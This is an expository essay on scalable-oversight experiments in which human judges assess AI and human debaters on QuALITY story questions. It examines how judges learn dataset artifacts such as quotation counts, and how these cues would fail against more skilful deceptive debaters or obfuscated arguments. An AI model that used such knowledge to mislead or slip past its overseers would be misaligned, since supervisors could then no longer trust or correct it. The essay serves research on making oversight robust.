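# How human judges in AI oversight experiments can learn the quirks of a dataset or protocol instead of general judging skill

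## How experiments with human judges work

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who supervise them. Researchers test possible methods by asking people to judge arguments about questions they could not answer alone, and counting how often they pick the right answer. The best-known studies use the same judges many times, so judges can learn patterns specific to the experiment instead of how to evaluate arguments. For example, a judge might see fifty debates about short stories she has never read, and in most of them the side that quoted the story more was right. In the next debate she picks the side with more quotations, without following the argument closely, and she is right again. Her record looks like general judging skill, but her accuracy would drop sharply against a debater who could find many genuine quotations to support a false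 answer.

The judge is invented, but her situation is close to the one that real participants face.

### Why the judge knows less than the debaters

Developers train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or score a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards what they prefer. This works only as far as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, pointed out that where people cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the method will train a model only to sound truthful. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, had already argued that only experiments on people can resolve the uncertainties about human reasoning and bias that such training depends on.

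To test an oversight method, researchers need questions that the judge can't answer alone, since otherwise there is nothing to oversee. But someone must be able to answer them, so that the judge's verdicts can be checked. The usual solution is sandwiching, in which people who lack some skill or knowledge that a task requires try to get good work out of a capable model, and experts who can do the task reliably then check the outcome. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues put it into practice in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) follows the same logic, measuring an oversight method by the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve when they supervise a model.

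Debate experiments often create the gap in knowledge more easily, by letting the debaters read a text that the judge can't see. The researchers have the answer key, so they can score every judgment. They use judge accuracy to measure how well the protocol works. The protocol is the set of rules for who argues, in what order and with what evidence. When there are two possible answers, random guessing is right 50% of the time. Hiding a text is a crude substitute for the gap between an AI system and a less capable supervisor. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that their design does not show what happens when the debaters are also better than the judge at reasoning or persuasion.

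*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using the oversight protocols tested in these experiments in production. If a study overstates how well people can judge, there is no record of real use that would expose the error.

### Debate and consultancy

In *debate*, two debaters argue for opposing answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. The method relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, the opponent can easily refute a false claim, the judge sees the refutation, and a system trained to win debates learns to avoid false claims. Experimenters usually don't let the debaters choose their answers. They assign the right answer to one debater, the correct side, and a wrong answer to the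 other, the incorrect side, so that they know which side the judge should pick.

The standard comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for one answer. That answer is correct half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%. The judge can question the adviser, but no opponent points out what the adviser leaves out. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person gets answers from one unreliable source and cannot check them independently.

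*Protocol gain* is the difference in judge accuracy between a protocol and whatever researchers compare it with. If judges reach 84% under debate and 74% under consultancy, the gain of debate over consultancy is 10 percentage points. The gain depends as much on consultancy accuracy as on debate accuracy. Advisers who are good at defending false answers lower consultancy accuracy, which raises the gain even if judges are no more accurate under debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites later work that criticises consultancy as a benchmark. Researchers can also compare a protocol with the no-argument baseline, in which judges see only the question and the answer options.

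### The QuALITY stories

Much of the evidence on human judges comes from one collection of reading questions, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), built to test whether language models could understand long texts. It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions on texts that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three quarters of the questions are about stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. Most of these stories are science fiction, largely from the 1950s to the 1970s.

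Pang and colleagues hired 22 freelance writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to write the questions. The writers read each passage in full and wrote ten questions about it, each with four answer options. Two groups of readers then answered the questions. One had 45 seconds per question to skim the text or search it for keywords, and the other read the whole text with no time limit. When most of the hurried readers got a question wrong and the careful readers got it right, the question went into a subset called HARD, and its writer earned a bonus. HARD contains 3,360 questions, about half of the total. On a sample of these, the majority answer of a new panel of careful readers was correct 89.1% of the time.

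The careful readers also marked the best "distractor" among the wrong options. Debate researchers use that mark to cut each question down to two options, the right answer and the best distractor.

Pang and colleagues split the collection into training, development and test portions with little overlap in writers, so that a model could not benefit from learning one writer's habits. The debate studies drew questions from both the training and development portions, so this safeguard did not apply to their human judges.

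In a QuALITY debate, the debaters read the story, but the judge sees only the question, the two answers and the arguments. The debater defending the wrong answer could invent a plot, so debaters can include quotations that the judge knows are verbatim. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), software checks each quotation for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It shows matching quotations in green and all others in yellow, and the researchers tell judges to trust only the green ones. A green quotation proves that the words occur in the story, but the judge still has to work out whether they support the answer, and sees only the passages that the debaters have chosen to show.

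Michael and colleagues reproduce a debate about "The Cool War", a story in which a Russian agent named Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans or wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and began at 50% for each answer. One debater quoted a passage in which two arrested Cuban agents claim that a Russian has framed them. The other quoted the arms deal itself, where Pashkov speaks in favour of any disturbance close to the United States. The judge moved to 70% for the second answer, asked both debaters for particular passages, then moved to 60% for the scapegoat answer and finished at 99% for it, which was correct. In a consultancy on the same question, where the adviser argued for the wrong answer, the judge did not reach the correct one.

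The winning judge chose the correct side because its quotations came from later in the story, the opponent had not contested them, and the scapegoating felt like the twist at the end. Unanswered evidence is a good reason in almost any debate, but a feeling for where the twist will come is useful mainly for judging debates about old science fiction.

### Two founding studies

Michael and colleagues collected their sessions at New York University between February and August 2023. They had 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team, who served as both debaters and judges. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The judge replied with comments and questions, stated a probability for each answer, and decided whether to go on or stop. The judge's score was

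score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once on 50% scores −1. One who continues twice and ends with 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.25. The formula makes it best, on average, to report one's real belief, and a leaderboard ranked judges by their average. It also rewards speed. A quick and fairly reliable sign of the right answer earns as much as a close reading of the arguments, and earns more if the close reading takes extra rounds.

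The study included 413 sessions. In 154 debates between humans, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in 96 consultancies with a human adviser (p = 0.04). Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of cases. In the remaining sessions, GPT-4, then a leading model from OpenAI, argued instead of humans. Debate had no advantage in these sessions, with judges right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4 arguing poorly for false answers.

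Khan and colleagues used AI debaters throughout and worked harder on making them persuasive. For each turn in the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen candidate arguments, and a model standing in for the judge selected the most convincing. Debates ran for three rounds, with at most 900 words in the whole transcript. In some sessions, which were static, judges only read a finished transcript, and in others they could question the debaters between rounds. Accuracy in debate was the same in both kinds of session. The 21 judges made 953 judgments on 47 test questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for judges who saw no arguments.

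Both studies found a gain of ten points for debate over consultancy, with different judges and very different debaters. That is somewhat reassuring, but both drew their questions from the HARD portion of QuALITY's Gutenberg stories, so any peculiarities of those questions could have affected both results. More recent experiments have used other material. For example, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) used claims about COVID-19.

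### Why the same people judge again and again

Judges are expensive to find and slow to train. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people at $35 an hour and gave them a week of practice. In the second week, the team screened them by how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions, and nine left the pool. The remaining judges then spent one to two hours practicing how to state their confidence accurately. Five weeks of trial experiments followed, and the main test took another four. After spending this much time and money, a research team has good reason to keep its judges. The project collected 6,476 human judgments, which is more than 200 per person even if all 30 recruits are counted. At New York University, participants averaged about 22 sessions each, but each session was a written exchange that could last many turns, and the work took nearly a year from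 the first pilots to the final results.

Besides considering cost, researchers want skilled judges, since a protocol that fails with beginners might work well with experienced people. This is why Michael and colleagues gave their judges *feedback* (telling a judge the correct answer after a judgment) after every session. Khan and colleagues gave feedback only during the initial training, to limit learning.

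In both the New York study and Khan and colleagues' human experiments, nobody judged more than one question about the same story, so judges could not carry over knowledge of a plot. They could still learn how the debaters behave, what kind of question the writers liked to ask and how the sessions tend to go, because those things stay the same from one story to the next. The New York team discussed such patterns in regular meetings about sessions that had gone wrong. One piece of advice from those meetings was to watch for AI arguments with very few quotations, as a sign that the model was defending the false answer. That was a reasonable belief about GPT-4 in 2023, but Michael and colleagues did not measure how far their judges acted on it.

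An experiment can avoid the problem by having each judge evaluate only one debate, so that nothing carries over from one debate to another. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. However, their judges were all new to the task, while people who supervised AI systems for a living would soon gain experience.

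## What separates an artifact from judging skill

The judge in the debate about "The Cool War" relied partly on unanswered evidence, which looks like judging skill, and partly on a feeling for plot twists, which looks like familiarity with the dataset. To define that difference exactly, we need to measure how well a sign predicts the correct answer and to tell whether it would still do so in another study.

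### Cue validity in a two-sided debate

A *cue* is any observable feature that a judge can use to guess which answer is right. In a debate, the judge compares the two sides on it, for example by noting which of them quoted more of the story. When the sides are level, the cue points to neither. Over a given set of debates, let *R* be the number in which the cue points to the correct side and *W* the number in which it points to the incorrect side. Its *cue validity* is

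*v* = *R* / (*R* + *W*)

Suppose that in 100 debates, both sides quote equally in 20, and the correct side quotes more in 60 of the other 80. The cue "trust the side that quotes more" then has a validity of 60/80, or 0.75. A validity of 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower misleads a judge who follows the cue. The same calculation works for consultancy, where a cue can only point towards the adviser's answer or away from it.

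Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) used this definition in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* for questions such as which of two German cities is larger. They distinguished validity from the *discrimination rate*, the share of cases in which the cue tells the two options apart. *Simple heuristics from the adaptive toolbox* adds a third quantity, *success*, which is the probability of choosing correctly. If a judge follows one cue and guesses when it doesn't separate the options, success is *dv* + (1 − *d*)/2, where *d* is the discrimination rate and *v* is validity. In the invented example that gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70, so a judge who understood none of the arguments would still be right 70% of the time. A perfect cue adds little if it rarely applies. Being the national capital always identified the larger German city, but it separated only 2% of the pairs, which raises success from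 50% to 51%.

A cue's validity is specific to a particular set of cases. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, calculated that when only one of two large West German cities had a team in the top football league, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. After reunification added more cities to the set, the figure was 87%. The cue doesn't help at all in comparing Hyderabad and Islamabad. Similarly, we learn little from a validity of 0.75 for quotations until we know who wrote the questions, who argued and under what rules.

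An *artifact* is a cue whose validity comes from a choice researchers made about the dataset or protocol. When researchers choose differently, its validity falls towards 0.5 or below. *Judging skill* is the ability to find the right answer from evidence and argument across questions, debaters and protocols.

The first debate experiment may already have contained an artifact. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two programs each named the digit in a handwritten image, then took turns revealing up to six pixels in total to a third program, the judge, which saw nothing else. They could reveal only the bright pixels that made up the digit. Successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues thought the bright-pixel rule was the likely cause, because it stopped an honest player from refuting an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would have a stroke. If liars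 had come to favour the 8, a person who judged hundreds of these games could do well by distrusting every claim of an 8. Without the rule, liars would lose their reason to favour that digit, and the judge's habit would no longer help.

### Five test cases

Three changes can expose an artifact: having new people write the questions, altering the procedure, and making the incorrect side better at lying. The five cues below differ greatly in how reliable they remain after these changes.

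Suppose the correct option usually has the more precise wording. This could easily happen, because a question writer can take a detail for the right answer straight from the story but has to invent the wrong answers. New writers might end the pattern by accident, or reverse it by putting false precision into the distractors. QuALITY's question writers had some reason to reverse it, because they earned bonuses for questions that fooled hurried readers. The pattern also depends on who writes the answers. If debaters wrote their own, as in the original proposal, a liar could make a false answer as precise as they liked. When the options are fixed in advance, even a more skilled liar can't change the wording, so a test that changed only the debaters would not reveal that the cue is an artifact.

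Michael and colleagues asked their judges to find the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, and they explained to everyone how the questions were created. This was a sensible way to handle ambiguous questions, but it in effect asked judges to think about the writers. Someone supervising an AI system usually has their own question, so there is no writer whose intentions they could guess.

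A cue can come from the difficulty of lying and still be an artifact. For example, the incorrect side may take longer to reply. Michael and colleagues saw this often enough that they hid both debaters' latest speeches from the judge until both had submitted. The delay has a real connection with lying, because it takes work to build a false case around a story that doesn't support it, and new question writers would probably not change that. But showing the speeches together removes the cue completely, so its discrimination rate drops to zero and there is no validity left to measure. A liar could also remove the cue by preparing in advance, and an honest debater who spent an hour looking for the perfect passage would make it point to the wrong side.

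The number of quotations is harder to classify. The incorrect side may have less to quote, because a story usually contains more support for what happened in it than for what did not. But a wrong answer that fooled people who searched the text for keywords may well have plenty of quotable sentences on its side. The count also can't separate the debaters if each has a fixed quotation allowance, as in the New York study, and both use all of it. A capable liar will fill the allowance with genuine sentences taken out of context. The count is therefore mostly an artifact, while working out whether the quoted words support the answer is judging skill. An observer can easily confuse the two because they lead to the same verdict in many debates.

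Self-contradiction looks like a much safer cue. If a debater makes two statements that can't both be true, at least one is false, regardless of who wrote the question or which protocol is used. Contradictions have less chance to appear when a debate has few turns, but this lowers the discrimination rate more than the validity. The validity does fall as liars improve. Suppose the incorrect side contradicts itself in 30% of debates and the correct side, through carelessness, in 5%. If these slips are independent, only the incorrect side contradicts itself in 28.5% of debates and only the correct side in 3.5%. The cue therefore discriminates in 32% of debates, and its validity is 28.5/32, or 0.89. If liars improve until they also slip in only 5% of debates, the validity falls to 0.5. Honest debaters do slip, and Michael and colleagues found that in 8% of the human debates that judges got wrong,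 the honest side had said something false and been caught. A skilled judge checks whether a contradiction affects the answer, which remains useful even when counting contradictions does not.

The last cue is evasion, where the incorrect side avoids a direct question. It can appear only if the judge can ask questions, and a tight word limit may force honest debaters to skip some of them. The cue would probably still work with new question writers, but not against a better liar. In the New York team's feedback meetings, participants playing a dishonest adviser learned that they could deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer, or pretend to comply with the judge's request. Judges learned not to believe a debater merely for engaging with them. When both sides have had this training, a smooth reply is almost no help in deciding who is right. Judges can still use a narrower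 cue, which is a debater's failure to produce a passage that should exist if the answer were true.

### The objection that all judgment uses imperfect cues

A critic could reply that these five cases show no difference in kind between an artifact and judging skill. The psychologist Egon Brunswik held that people infer most of what they need to know from fallible signs. The Brunswik Society (2025) gives the example of weather forecasting, where today's temperature and rainfall are imperfect indicators of tomorrow's weather. On this view, a judge who follows a chain of refutations is also using cues, such as a point that nobody answered. Skill would then differ from an artifact only in that its cues work in more settings.

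The critic can add that crude cues often do well. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated a method called Take The Best, which picks the larger of two cities using only the most valid cue that distinguishes them. It was at least as accurate as every competing method, including multiple regression, which weighs all the cues together. By that standard, a judge who always picks the side with more quotations may be using an efficient method.

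The critic is right that an artifact and a judging skill differ in range, but range is what a researcher needs when using today's debates to predict how well people will supervise different and stronger systems. Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the validities of their cues from the same 83 cities on which they then tested the method, so they measured how well simple rules work in the setting the cues came from. Researchers do the same when they test a judge on QuALITY stories after she has learned her cues from other QuALITY stories.

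Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, wanted experimenters to sample situations from the environment they hoped to draw conclusions about, much as they already sampled people. Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students one set of questions that was sampled this way and one that was not. In the first, students compared the populations of cities drawn at random from the larger cities of West Germany. The second consisted of general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. Test writers tend to choose such questions because they are difficult or misleading. (Few people know that Rome is farther north than New York.) When students said they were 100% sure, they were right 90.8% of the time on the random sample and 72.4% of the time on the general-knowledge questions. The sets also differed in subject, so selection may not explain the whole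 gap.

The HARD questions in QuALITY were also selected, in their case because hurried readers got them wrong. Some cues that work in ordinary reading, such as preferring the answer that shares striking words with the text, should therefore fail on them. A judge who gets feedback can learn to prefer the less obvious answer. The questions a supervisor would ask an AI system haven't been filtered this way, so the obvious answer to them may well be right.

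### Cues that work because debaters lie badly

The New York team told judges that GPT-4 often gave itself away when asked about the other answer. It is debatable whether using this weakness counts as skill. We want judges to catch liars by their mistakes, and a judge who missed obvious ones would be a poor supervisor. But the definition of an artifact includes construction choices such as the choice of debaters, and this weakness was specific to one model at one time.

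Judges did much better against a lying GPT-4 than against a lying human. When the adviser defended the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time with GPT-4 and 60% of the time with a human. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, they were right only 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied poorly partly because OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and honest. A developer could train a model differently, so a judge can't count on that weakness in a system that is trying to deceive. Judges also differed from one another far more in the GPT-4 consultancies than in any other setting, according to the team's statistical model. That estimate is rough because there were only 76 sessions, but it would make sense if some judges had learned to trap GPT-4 and others had not.

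Michael and colleagues acknowledge that how their judges decide depends on what they believe about the debaters' behaviour and skill. In the original proposal, a judge could simply vote against anyone caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied deliberately, believing it would help the true answer. Without the rule, a judge who spots a false statement has to estimate how often honest debaters make them. The judge also has to estimate the opponent's skill, because an unanswered argument is strong evidence only if the opponent was good enough to answer it. Both estimates go out of date when the debaters change, even if the judge's reasoning was sound. The 84% accuracy therefore describes these judges paired with these debaters, and judging skill must include noticing that the debaters have changed and revising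 one's expectations of them.

If truth has a built-in advantage in debate, better liars may matter less than this suggests. Irving and colleagues argued that a lie has to fit all the surrounding facts. In one of their examples, two debaters disagree about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The honest debater points to the cat's green eye, and the liar calls it a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would continue above or below that spot, so the liar needs another lie. In the digit experiment, the programs searched through possible moves with full access to the judge, so the liars were strong. The honest side still won 88.9% of six-pixel games when the liar had to name a digit in advance, compared with 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Part of that gap arises because naming the digit left the judge with two options instead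 of ten, but the liar also had an easier task when it could change its story during the game.

Khan and colleagues found a similar advantage in language. In a tournament among 20 versions of AI debaters, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, more persuasive debaters improved more at defending correct answers than incorrect ones. In consultancy, advisers optimised for persuasion improved more at defending incorrect answers. This is some evidence that an opponent helps keep judges from being misled as dishonest debaters become more persuasive, at least when the debates are about stories and the quotations are checked by software.

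That protection may have limits. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a misleading argument can let a compelling lie beat the correct answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a more specific danger called the *obfuscated argument*, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a flaw. The opponent can only guess where the flaw is, so the judge never gets a decisive refutation. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this problem in 2020 in debates about physics questions. Michael and colleagues did not find it to be a significant problem, but their debates were about short stories, which give a liar less room to obfuscate than a long technical argument would.

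Even if Irving and colleagues are right, the advantage they describe depends on an opponent who can expose the lie. It doesn't ensure that lies will show surface signs such as thin quotation or clumsy evasion, because a better liar can remove those signs while the lie stays refutable. A judge who relies on clumsiness may score as well against today's debaters as a judge who follows the refutations, but only the second judge keeps most of her accuracy against the better liar.

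### Biases that judges bring with them

Judges also have preferences that they did not learn in the study. Someone who has always found long answers convincing will favour them from the first debate, before receiving any feedback. Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Such a bias can easily lower accuracy, because it formed independently of which side is right in the experiment. A learned artifact normally raises accuracy within the study, because the judge learned to use it by seeing that it led to right answers, but it harms judgment elsewhere.

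A judge's existing bias can mix with a cue she learns during the experiment. If the correct side happens to write more, a judge who prefers long arguments will score well from the start, and feedback will then reinforce her preference. The same feedback might weaken it if the incorrect side writes more. To tell a bias from a learned cue, researchers need to know how the judge behaved before she received any feedback.

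Common precautions against bias do not remove every artifact. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favoured longer arguments and were swayed by the order of the debaters, so they limited argument length and had the AI judges assess each debate twice, once in each order. Swapping the order cancels a preference for whoever comes first, but a judge can still pick out the correct option by its precise wording, which is the same in either position.

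The review of judges' mistakes by Michael and colleagues can't separate biases the judges arrived with from cues they learned over months of sessions. It found that judges had relied on superficial behaviour in 13% of the wrongly judged human debates and had been persuaded by rhetoric and style in 8%. The team labelled only wrong verdicts, so the review didn't count cases where a superficial cue led a judge to the right answer.

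## How feedback and practice teach a judge a cue

A judge can learn a cue during a study if some feature differs between the two sides and she finds out afterwards which side was right. Suppose she notices in her fifth debate that one debater quotes whole sentences while the other quotes fragments. She votes for the side with fragments, and the screen shows that the other answer was correct. After this happens twice more, she starts checking the quotations, and in the next debate she adds a few points of probability to the side that quotes whole sentences. That side is right, so she relies on the cue a little more the next time.

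The judge may never put the rule into words. She learns from the feedback that her verdict was right, but not why, so it reinforces a habit that works everywhere in the same way as one that works only on these stories. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* describes the underlying assumption, which comes from Brunswik's followers, that people tune their use of cues to the statistics of their setting.

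### How many revealed answers it takes

We can estimate how fast this learning happens by imagining an ideal observer who keeps a perfect count of how often one cue is right. She considers only two possibilities, that the cue has a validity of 0.7 or that it is worthless, with a validity of 0.5, and at first she thinks them equally likely. Each time the cue points to the right answer, she multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Each time it points to the wrong answer, she multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. After ten debates in which the cue is right seven times and wrong three times, the odds are about 2.3 to 1 in favour of 0.7.

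If the validity really is 0.7, each revealed answer gives her on average

0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.12 bits

of evidence, where one bit doubles the odds. Odds of 20 to 1 require log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, so she needs about 36 answers. A cue with a validity of 0.8 gives 0.28 bits per answer, and about 16 answers are enough. At 0.6 she needs about 150. Only debates in which the cue separates the two sides count towards these totals. If it separates them in 80% of debates, 36 answers take about 45 debates.

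Real judges track many cues at once and need more answers to learn one. Suppose the observer believes that only one in twenty of the features she could watch is informative. She starts with odds of 19 to 1 against any particular feature, and needs about 72 answers to reach 20 to 1 in its favour. A real judge also forgets earlier debates, and she may not have thought of the feature that matters.

She can also easily learn a cue that predicts nothing. A worthless cue has about a 5% chance of pointing to the right side in eight or more of ten debates. If she watches twenty unrelated worthless cues, there is about a 68% chance that at least one will do this well. Early practice can therefore teach her false patterns as well as real artifacts. But a judge doesn't need 20-to-1 odds to act on a cue. After the ten debates above, the observer's best estimate of its validity is already 0.64, which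 justifies relying on it a little. The calculation suggests that a judge can learn a strong cue within a few dozen sessions and that a weak one probably takes hundreds.

### The lens model

Once a judge has formed a habit, her accuracy depends on how well the habit fits the cases in front of her. Psychologists describe this fit with Brunswik's *lens model*, in which cues stand between the judge and a fact that she can't observe directly. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the standard equation, which dates from 1964:

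*r*ₐ = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √[(1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²)]

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the terms with an example. Three pathologists looked at 193 biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and judged how severe each case was. The researcher compared their judgments with how long the patients lived.

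- *r*ₐ, *achievement*, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth, here between judged severity and survival.
- *R*ₑ, *predictability*, is how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the truth. It is low if the slides contain little information about survival.
- *R*ₛ, *consistency*, is how closely a weighted sum of the cues follows the judge's own judgments. It is high if a pathologist treats similar slides alike.
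- *G*, *matching*, is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high if the pathologist gives weight to the features that really go with survival.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It rises above zero if the judge makes good use of something the researcher did not measure, or combines the cues in a way that a weighted sum can't capture.

The pathologists' achievement was −0.001, so their ratings of severity had practically no linear relationship with survival.

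In a debate study, the truth is which answer is correct, and the cues are differences between the sides. Correlations are awkward for verdicts with only two possible values, and researchers have a logistic version of the equation for these, but the ordinary version is enough to show what happens when the debaters change. Suppose there are two unrelated cues, which side quotes more and which side has made a point that its opponent could not answer. Among the original debaters, the truth has a correlation of 0.6 with quotation and 0.4 with unanswered points. Judge A has learned to rely mostly on quotation, so her verdicts have correlations of 0.8 with quotation and 0.4 with unanswered points. Judge B relies mostly on unanswered points, and her correlations are 0.4 and 0.8. If *C* is zero, each judge's achievement is the sum of the products, which for Judge A is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64.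 Suppose the debaters are then replaced with better liars, who quote as much as honest debaters do, so that quotation has no relation to the truth.

| | Original debaters | Better liars |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability (*R*ₑ) | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Judge A: matching (*G*) | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Judge A: achievement (*r*ₐ) | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Judge B: matching (*G*) | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Judge B: achievement (*r*ₐ) | 0.56 | 0.32 |

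Neither judge has changed her habits, and both stay at a consistency of 0.89. Judge A would have ranked first on a leaderboard in the original study, but with the new debaters Judge B's achievement is twice Judge A's. Both judges do worse because the task has become less predictable, and Judge A's achievement falls further because her weights no longer match the task.

Matching can also fall when the same information reaches the judge in a different form. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* compared nurses' assessments of written cases with their assessments of physically simulated patients. The nurses were less accurate with the simulated patients because their matching fell, while their consistency stayed about the same. So a researcher can't conclude that a judge's cues still work just because she applies them consistently.

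*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* points out that research based on the regression model has concentrated on achievement rather than on the mental process behind it. A high weight on quotation in the equation shows that a judge's verdicts follow quotation, but she may be responding to something else that tends to accompany it. Karelaia and Hogarth found that *C* averaged 0.13 when people had to identify or assess the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. They suggest that people were using information the investigators had left out. A debate transcript comes with no list of cues, so a researcher who counts only quotations and words could easily miss the cue that a judge has learned.

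### Whether revealed answers are enough

The evidence that people benefit from seeing the right answer, which the account so far assumes, is weaker than one might expect. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. In 163 tasks where people had a chance to learn, achievement rose by 0.18, or 44%, from beginning to end, over an average of 103 trials. But after accounting for other differences between the tasks, they found no evidence that revealing outcomes helped. Explaining people's own habits to them didn't help either. Feedback about the task itself, such as how strongly each cue relates to the truth, did help.

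Earlier experiments they cite found that outcomes help in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones. One likely reason is that even a good cue often fails. A cue with a validity of 0.7 is wrong three times in ten, and a judge who changes her rule after every failure never settles on one. Debates are complex and uncertain, so revealed answers alone may teach a judge less than the ideal observer would learn from them.

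The same analysis also suggests that debate is a fairly good setting for learning cues. People improved more when they had to infer the cues than when the experimenter supplied them, although initial performance differed between the two groups of tasks. Learning made the largest difference where cues overlapped, and none where they were independent. Cues in a debate probably overlap, since a debater whose answer the story supports may quote more, dodge fewer questions and contradict herself less. An experienced colleague who tells a judge which features go with lying is providing information about the task, which is the type of feedback that helped.

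### Kind and wicked learning environments

Even effective feedback prepares a judge only for cases like the ones she practised on. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, distinguish the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it. They call a learning environment *kind* if the information in the two settings closely matches and *wicked* if it does not, and they regard a kind environment as necessary for accurate inference.

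On this definition, the same practice can be kind for one purpose and wicked for another. Judging fifty debates about QuALITY stories is kind preparation for judging another with similar question writers and debaters. It may be wicked preparation for supervising a system that lies more skilfully about a computer program. Judge A's record with the original debaters doesn't reveal this problem, because her cue works with them. Hogarth and colleagues propose making learning environments kinder, and report that this improves people's judgments of probability. For oversight, that would mean practising on the debaters and questions a judge will later face, which is difficult when the judge is preparing for systems that nobody has built yet.

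A supervisor at work may also get no feedback, and so could go on following a cue indefinitely after it stops working. Kaufmann and colleagues left studies with feedback out of their analysis because they thought such studies were unlike working life. Doctors, for example, often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, because the patient goes elsewhere or the case remains uncertain. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that people who use a debate system in practice may not get the immediate feedback that the judges in their study had.

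### Learning opportunities in the two founding studies

Participants in the New York study had many chances to learn. After every session, the software showed everyone the correct answer, and each participant then filled out a form. Judges were asked to explain why they had got the answer right or wrong and how sound their reasoning looked in retrospect, which in effect encouraged them to look for patterns. Three leaderboards ranked people as judges, as correct debaters and as incorrect debaters, although pay did not depend on the scores. The team also met regularly to review failed sessions, and compiled a shared list of advice from these reviews.

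Michael and colleagues had a good reason for this. They wanted to approximate a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no participant could do better by changing strategy alone, and had time to collect only a limited number of debates. But feedback that corrects a judge's mistakes can also reinforce the judge's reliance on artifacts of the dataset or protocol.

The ideal observer gives a rough idea of what these judges could have learned. They judged about 22 sessions each on average. If a cue separated the sides in every session, 22 answers would bring the observer to odds of about 6 to 1 for a cue with a validity of 0.7, and about 70 to 1 for a cue with a validity of 0.8. The same people also served as debaters and advisers. They filled these roles 404 times across the 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, or about 21 times per person, and each of these sessions also ended with a revealed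 answer. Participants who had defended a false answer knew something about how such answers are defended when they later judged. Counting both roles, the average participant saw about 43 sessions, more than the 36 the observer would need for a cue with a validity of 0.7.

Judges had much less individual experience with cues specific to GPT-4, with 163 sessions, or fewer than nine per judge. Group reviews could have mattered most for these cues, because judges could learn from one another's sessions. By the time regular reviews began, participants already had plenty of experience with human debates, and most of the discussion was about consultancy and AI debaters. Reviewing failures helps expose cues that judges have trusted too much, but it is less useful for estimating how often a cue works.

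The judges could also learn about particular people. Participants found out who else was in a session only after filling out the form, which asked whether they could guess. In a group of 19, a judge would meet the same debaters repeatedly. She could learn how one student argues when the story supports his answer, a cue that would be useless outside the group.

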